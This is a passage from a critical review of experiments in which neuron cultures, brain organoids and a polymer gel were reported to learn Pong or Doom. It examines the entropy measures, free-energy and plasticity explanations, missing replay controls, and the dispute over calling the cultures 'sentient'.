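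The published version appeared in *Cell Reports* in 2026. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports 46 per cent against 4.5 per cent for random training. This somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the higher figure comes from the experiments that never switched between conditions. The like-for-like comparison in the preprint is 22.8 against 4.4 per cent, which is still a large difference. But the preprint's tests count cycles as separate observations although many come from the same organoid, the same weakness as in the Pong study.

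Robbins and colleagues designed the random condition partly to resemble the feedback used in the DishBrain experiment. Balancing times were significantly longer with random training than with none (p = 0.031), but only three cycles in each group were proficient, out of 68 with random training (4.4 per cent) and 131 without training (2.3 per cent). The resemblance to DishBrain is loose, because the tissue, task and pulses all differed and the random condition had no orderly signal after success. Still, the result gives only faint support to the idea that disorderly feedback alone can teach a network much.

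The organoids did not retain their skill either. UC Santa Cruz reports that performance fell back to its starting level after the 45-minute rest.

### The Doom demonstration

Cortical Labs' 2026 Doom demonstration is much weaker evidence of learning by neurons. In Pong, fixed rules turn the ball's position into pulses, but in Doom, a reinforcement learning algorithm receives information about the game and learns which of eight channels to stimulate. The program then reads activity from seven areas of the chip to move, turn or shoot. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* argues that the cells may be acting as an unreliable game controller for an algorithm that would play better without them. Cortical Labs replies that rewards still improved after it froze the part of the software that chooses the stimulation. That would be useful evidence, but the company gave no figures.

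Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, tested the public code without any living neurons. With the simulated neural signal intact, 27 per cent of episodes on the main machine passed a modest score threshold, compared with 7 per cent when noise replaced the signal and 8 per cent with no signal. The agent never killed an enemy. Buntz concludes that the system is not simply software playing by itself, because it did worse without a structured signal. But if the code can improve that much with no cells attached, a similar improvement with a living culture would not show that the neurons had learned.

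## Judging the claims about free energy, embodiment and sentience

Kagan and colleagues use the free energy principle to explain the cells' improvement, argue that it depended on embodiment, and call the result sentience. Each claim needs evidence beyond the scores, because longer rallies do not show why the cells improved.

### Entropy as a stand-in for surprise

Nobody can read a culture's internal model off a chip, so the team could not calculate its free energy. They measured the entropy of its firing instead. Entropy is average surprise. It is zero when an observer can be certain whether a spike will come and highest when the odds are even. The team divided the electrodes into 18 clusters of 50 neighbours and calculated, for each cluster in each tenth of a second,

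H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a spike. They then averaged over clusters and time. They predicted that entropy would be lower during play and would jump after the random pulses that followed a miss. Both things happened. Mean entropy was lower in play than at rest, and it rose after random feedback (t = 4.89), with no change at the matching moments of rest.

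This measure depends heavily on how much a culture fires. A spike probability of 0.1 gives 0.47 bits, 0.2 gives 0.72, and the maximum is 1 bit at 0.5. A culture that merely fires more can therefore score higher on surprise, and a dead culture would score zero. To correct for this, Kagan and colleagues divided the entropy by the number of spikes. The normalised figure also rose after random feedback (t = 19.3). It was still lower in play than at rest before feedback, but that difference disappeared afterwards.

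After dividing by the number of spikes, the result still depends on firing, but in the opposite direction. If p is the share of a cluster's electrodes that record a spike, a p of 0.1 means five spikes and 0.094 bits per spike, while a p of 0.2 means ten spikes and 0.072 bits per spike.

This supports the paper on one point. A uniform rise in firing would raise the raw figure and lower the normalised one, but both rose after random feedback, so the pulses probably changed how the spikes were distributed as well as how many there were. Spreading the same number of spikes more evenly is enough to raise both figures. For example, two clusters with spike probabilities of 0.3 and 0 have an average entropy of 0.44 bits, while two clusters at 0.15 each have an average of 0.61 bits. Random pulses at eight sites might well spread the firing in any tissue that responds to pulses, whether or not it has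 a model of the game.

The results from the Silent condition fit the theory poorly. After a miss, normalised entropy was even higher in this condition than after random pulses. If entropy tracks surprise and cells learn to avoid surprise, the Silent cultures should have learned at least as well as the others, yet they did not improve significantly during sessions. Kagan and colleagues reply that entropy inside a culture need not match the unpredictability of its input, and that silence may not give "the same impetus for learning". They may be right, but then high entropy counts as a sign of surprise after noise and not after silence, and it is hard to see what result would have counted against the theory.

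Another, simpler explanation is that cells that receive no pulses probably fire less, and fewer spikes mean more entropy per spike. The paper gives only the normalised figure for this comparison, so testing this explanation would require checking the spike counts in the public archive.

### From low entropy to low free energy

Free energy can exceed surprise by any amount, so even a perfect measurement of surprise would not show that free energy was low.

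The entropy of firing is also not quite the same as surprise in the theory's sense, which is how unexpected a culture's input is under the culture's own model. The team measured how variable the culture's output was, using frequencies they had counted themselves. If the same five electrodes in a cluster recorded a spike in every window, the formula would give 0.47 bits each time, even though the pattern would be perfectly predictable.

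A fall in entropy between early and late play, as the rallies lengthen, would help link entropy to learning. But the reported comparison is between play and rest, and resting cultures received no pulses, so the stimulation itself may account for the difference.

Kagan and colleagues describe these results as supportive but "not conclusive", and say that future work should include an explicit generative model, a model of how hidden states of the world produce the input. Isomura, whose earlier cultures had inspired the project, said in Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* that it was not yet clear whether the neurons acted to make their environment predictable or responded to some other aspect of the signals.

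### Ordinary plasticity as a rival account

The pulses could also act directly on the connections between cells. Neurons that repeatedly fire together tend to strengthen their connections, which is called Hebbian plasticity, while slower homeostatic processes keep overall activity within bounds. The 100 Hz burst after a hit arrives just after the activity that moved the paddle and could stabilise the connections behind it, while the strong, scattered pulses after a miss could disrupt them. Over many rallies, firing patterns that led to hits would tend to persist. The NESS (2022), a sceptical blog, described the experiment in a similar way, with predictable stimulation reinforcing chance firings in the right direction.

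Kagan and colleagues propose this mechanism themselves, as a way cells might minimise free energy. But it would work just as well if the cells predicted nothing, so evidence for it doesn't support the theory.

They do report more "functional plasticity" during play. They averaged the electrodes' positions on the chip, weighted by the number of spikes at each, and found that this centre of firing moved further from its resting position during play than during rest. But they measured it while pulses were driving the cells near the stimulating electrodes, which would shift the centre even if no connection had changed. A measurement at rest after the session would be more informative.

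An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts. After each miss, the program would deliver a fixed pattern with the same voltage and number of pulses as the random feedback. The pattern would stop being surprising once a culture had learned it, so if unpredictability drives the learning, the cells should have much less reason to avoid misses. If they improved anyway, the strength of the pulses would be a better explanation than their unpredictability.

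Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, including Razi, Kagan and Isomura, defend the original explanation in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023). They argue that reinforcement learning cannot account for the result, because nobody knows what a culture finds rewarding. An experimenter who accepts the free energy principle does know that a culture finds surprise aversive.

They support this with a simulation. A ball moved diagonally around a box of 5 by 6 units, and an artificial agent controlled a paddle one unit wide. The agent received 30 on-or-off signals, one for each position in the box, and every miss made all of them random. It started with almost no information about which hidden states produced which signals. After 512 time steps it had learned that the states corresponding to a miss led to unpredictable input, and it chose moves that avoided them. The same agent struggled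 in a box of 8 by 4 units, but a version given the goal of hitting the ball mastered this harder game in under three minutes of simulated play.

The simulation usefully shows that avoiding unpredictable input can be enough to learn a version of Pong. It cannot show that the neurons learned that way, because the researchers built the agent to minimise expected free energy. They also gave it a ready-made cycle of 40 hidden states and a control with three settings, and it is unclear what would correspond to these in a flat layer of cells. Their argument against reinforcement learning does not apply to the plasticity account, because a burst of pulses can strengthen recently active connections even if the culture finds nothing rewarding.

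### Embodiment and the missing control

In the DishBrain paper, a system is embodied if it has a boundary between inside and outside and receives feedback about how its actions affect the outside. Any culture in a closed loop meets this definition, so the label is hard to dispute. The claim that cultures need such feedback to learn, however, can be tested.

Kagan and colleagues conclude that information alone is insufficient for learning, mainly because cultures in the No-feedback condition received the ball's position but did not improve. They also cite work on mice in which breaking the link between movement and vision affected the development of the visual cortex. The conclusion goes too far as a claim about all learning, since Isomura's cultures had learned to separate signals in an open loop. It is more plausible for learning to control something, because a system with no access to the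 results of its actions has little basis for improving them.

The two conditions also differed in more than whether feedback depended on play. Unlike the No-feedback cultures, the Stimulus cultures received bursts, random pulses and pauses, any of which might have changed the cells' activity regardless of timing. Cultures that fired more tended to have longer rallies, so the extra stimulation might have raised scores simply by making the cells more active. Kagan and colleagues call their conclusions "tentative" because the statistics of the stimulation differed between conditions.

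A replay control would test whether the stimulation alone improves play. One culture plays normally while the program records the time, place and voltage of every pulse. A second culture then receives the same pulses, but its firing has no effect on them. Afterwards both cultures play a short normal game. If both have improved, the stimulation was enough, but if only the first has, the link between action and consequence mattered.

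No two cultures have the same wiring, so the experimenters would need many pairs and would have to choose at random which culture in each pair played first. They would also need the short test because they could not fairly score the second culture's firing during the replay, when the position pulses encode where the ball was relative to the first culture's paddle.

A full replay removes both a culture's moment-to-moment control of its input and the connection between its performance and the feedback. A variant could remove only that connection. The second culture would steer its own paddle and receive live position pulses, but the bursts and random pulses would arrive at the times of the first culture's hits and misses. This is the comparison needed to test the paper's argument, because the No-feedback cultures apparently kept moment-to-moment control too.

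Kagan and colleagues list further experiments to do, including decoupling stimulation from the game and lengthening the delay between the cells' firing and its effect. If the link between firing and effect matters, learning should fade as the delay grows. Their later comparison with learning algorithms relied on gameplay recordings, so it does not supply the control with decoupled stimulation. The Santa Cruz organoid experiments come closer. Adaptive training did far better than random pulses, which suggests that the link between performance and stimulation mattered there. However, the two kinds of training also differed in the pattern of the pulses, and replaying the adaptive pulses regardless of performance would have prevented this difference.

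### What the cells must do to count as sentient

The argument for sentience relies on defining a sentient system as one that is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The cultures changed their firing in response to stimulation and played better. If the improvement is real, they are sentient by this definition, and the dispute is over whether to accept it.

An ordinary thermostat senses the temperature and responds to it, but its rule never changes, so one could say that it isn't adaptive. That is harder to say of a thermostat that learns how long a house takes to warm up and starts the heating earlier on cold mornings. It takes in information, changes its internal settings and performs better as a result, yet few people would call it sentient.

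Friston and colleagues tightened the definition of sentience in 2023. They call behaviour reactive if it merely responds to stimuli, sentient if the system plans by predicting the sensory consequences of its actions, and intentional if it works towards a chosen end state. They class thermostats as reactive, and suggest that insects might be sentient and mammals intentional. In their view, neuronal cultures may be sentient but not intentional. But a thermostat that learns arguably still counts as sentient under this definition, because it acts on a forecast of how the room will respond.

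The stricter definition also requires more evidence about the neurons. A culture could play well just by reacting, moving the paddle up whenever an "above" electrode was active. Kagan and colleagues offer one hint that the neurons do more than react. In the caption to a video of the game, they point out that after a hit the paddle often moves toward where the ball will end up before the ball has reached the far wall. But one representative video is weak evidence. A better test would be to stop the position pulses partway through the ball's approach and check whether the paddle still went to the right place.

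### A gel in the same game

The problem is sharper with a non-living material. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a water-rich polymer gel to a simulated game of Pong modelled on the DishBrain set-up. An electric field draws hydrogen ions towards the stimulated part of the gel. The ions gather fairly quickly but take much longer to spread out again once the field is off, so each stimulation leaves a trace that affects the next. The gel conducts better where the ions have gathered, which the researchers can detect by applying a small voltage and measuring the current.

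They encoded the game as stimulation and used the ion readings to move the paddle. Performance improved over time, and they report control experiments that support the result. They attribute the improvement to memory in the distribution of ions. If ions collect where the ball has often been, and the paddle follows the ions, some improvement would be unsurprising.

Strong and colleagues present the gel, like the neurons, as reducing its free energy, but using the same term for both is misleading. Their equations for the gel add up electrical and chemical energy, whereas variational free energy measures how well a model fits its observations. A gel can lower its electrical and chemical energy without having anything one could usefully call a model.

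The gel satisfies the 2022 definition of sentience about as well as the neurons do, unless "adaptive" means more than changing with experience and doing better. ScienceAlert sensibly said that the gel's memory does not make it sentient, and quoted Strong as saying that the next step was to find out whether it was learning at all. The same caution applies to DishBrain, because a rising Pong score need not be evidence of learning. But neither the cell-free chips nor the kidney cells improved, so it doesn't follow that neurons work like a gel.

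### The dispute over the word

The word "sentience" has no agreed meaning. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* describes a range from merely responding to stimuli, which would include plants, to having experiences that feel good or bad. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who writes on sentience in animals and AI, uses the word for the capacity to have such experiences. The neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* because some writers use it to mean felt experience and others use it to mean responsiveness, and he cites the DishBrain paper as an example of the latter. The Pong results provide no evidence for or against sentience in Birch's sense, and the team did not claim otherwise. Kagan told Scientific American that the neurons show no signs of consciousness.

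Readers could easily have thought otherwise from the title, which states that neurons "exhibit sentience" without defining the word. In March 2023, *Neuron* published a letter of protest, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote it, and 28 others commented on the draft and signed. Balci and colleagues defend the scientific community's negative reaction as legitimate and challenge the central claim that a layer of cortical neurons can display intelligent and sentient behaviour. Their complaints included overselling, unsupported terms and the omission of earlier studies.

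All ten DishBrain authors, with Razi listed second, replied in the same issue in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They say they meant "sentience" to be "deflationary and principled", a technical term like others in work on the free energy principle, where "surprise" is a quantity and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They had added a clear definition during peer review. They accept that the DishBrain paper's introduction left out the earlier studies Balci and colleagues had identified, which they attribute to lack of space, and they propose that papers in this field include glossaries.

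The reply is persuasive about what Kagan and colleagues meant by "sentience", since their definition clearly requires no feeling. It is much less persuasive about whether readers understood the word that way. Kagan and colleagues point out that a sentiment analysis found under 9 per cent of the response to be negative, but some readers may have been enthusiastic because they misunderstood the word.

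In *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, Monash University's announcement of the result, Razi spoke of teaching cell cultures a task "in which they exhibit sentience" by controlling the paddle "via sensing". He was using "sentience" in its technical sense. But he went on to predict far-reaching consequences for technology, health and society, and to describe an "incredibly powerful and cheap biological intelligence", which hardly sounds deflationary. Tara Spires-Jones, commenting for the Science Media Centre when the paper came out, was enthusiastic but called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

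### The risk of suffering

Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, take the DishBrain team's theory more seriously than most critics do. In an earlier ethics commentary, Kagan and some of his colleagues had argued that responding to stimuli is very different from being conscious, and that it would be wrong to ban such research as a precaution. Using a theory that ties consciousness to how a system integrates information, they found no evidence of consciousness in current brain organoids. Milford and colleagues think this is the wrong theory to choose, because people who explain their cultures by the free energy principle should judge the risk by an account of consciousness that fits the same principle.

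Mark Solms, who developed his account partly with Friston, holds roughly that feelings register how well a system is keeping its free energy down, so that rising free energy feels bad. If he is right, training that surprises the cells after every mistake could work by hurting the system, provided it is complex enough to feel anything. Milford and colleagues, who do not say that this has happened, think DishBrain itself may well not be conscious but that later versions "very possibly may be", and they recommend proportionate caution.

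Testing DishBrain directly for consciousness would be difficult. One clinical method estimates consciousness by disturbing the brain with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex the response is. Milford and colleagues expect that DishBrain has too few neurons to score highly. They add that nobody would know how to interpret its score, since even human infants score differently from adults.

The argument depends on a disputed theory of consciousness, so someone who rejects that theory can reject the conclusion. It applies most strongly to the DishBrain team. In the Monash announcement, Friston said that the cultures "have no sense of reward and punishment", yet a year later he and his co-authors described surprise as what such a network finds aversive. "Aversive" may only mean that the network tends to avoid it. But for its definition of sentience, the DishBrain paper cites *Sentience and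 the Origins of Consciousness*, which Friston wrote with Wanja Wiese and Allan Hobson, so it is not obvious that the theory can supply the modest meaning of "sentience" without the one that involves consciousness.
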